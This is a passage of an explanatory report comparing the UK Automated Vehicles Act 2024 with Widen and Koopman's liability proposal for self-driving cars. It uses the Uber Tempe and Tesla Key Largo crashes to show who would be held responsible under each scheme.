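The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns responsibility when a car is approved, before any crash. The government must set safety principles aimed at making the cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". A company must take responsibility for how each approved car drives, and regulators can fine it or withdraw the approval. While the software is driving, the person in the driving seat, whom the Act calls the "user-in-charge", cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives. This protection ends if the car signals them to take over and they don't do so in the time allowed.

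The Act also makes it a crime for the company to withhold safety information from regulators or give them false information, with a more serious offence if this leads to a death or serious injury. An older law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, covers compensation. The car's insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer.

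| | Widen and Koopman | UK law |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for the software | A reasonable human driver, applied after a crash | Careful and competent human drivers, applied before approval |
| Who pays the victim | The manufacturer, if the software drove negligently | The insurer, without proof of negligence |
| Person asked to take over | At least ten seconds before any blame | Protected until the time allowed runs out |
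| Cars that a person must watch | Covered by rules for shared control | Outside the scheme, so the person is still the driver |

The UK scheme is better for victims because they don't have to show that anyone drove badly, and it lets a regulator act before anyone is hurt. Widen and Koopman's proposal needs no new agency, so a US state could adopt it fairly easily. It also covers cars like those in Tempe and Key Largo, though it would have changed little for Uber, which was already liable for its employee's negligence. In Key Largo, a court would first have had to decide how much of the driving the software was doing, since McGee was controlling the speed.

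Under the UK Act, Vasquez and McGee would still have been legally responsible as drivers. The Act counts a car as driving itself only if nobody has to monitor it and be ready to step in immediately, and both Uber's test car and a Tesla on Autopilot require someone to do that. For driver assistance, the Act mainly restricts marketing, by letting the government ban terms that could make people think a car drives itself when it doesn't. The government said in 2025 that it aimed to have the whole Act in force in the second half of 2027.
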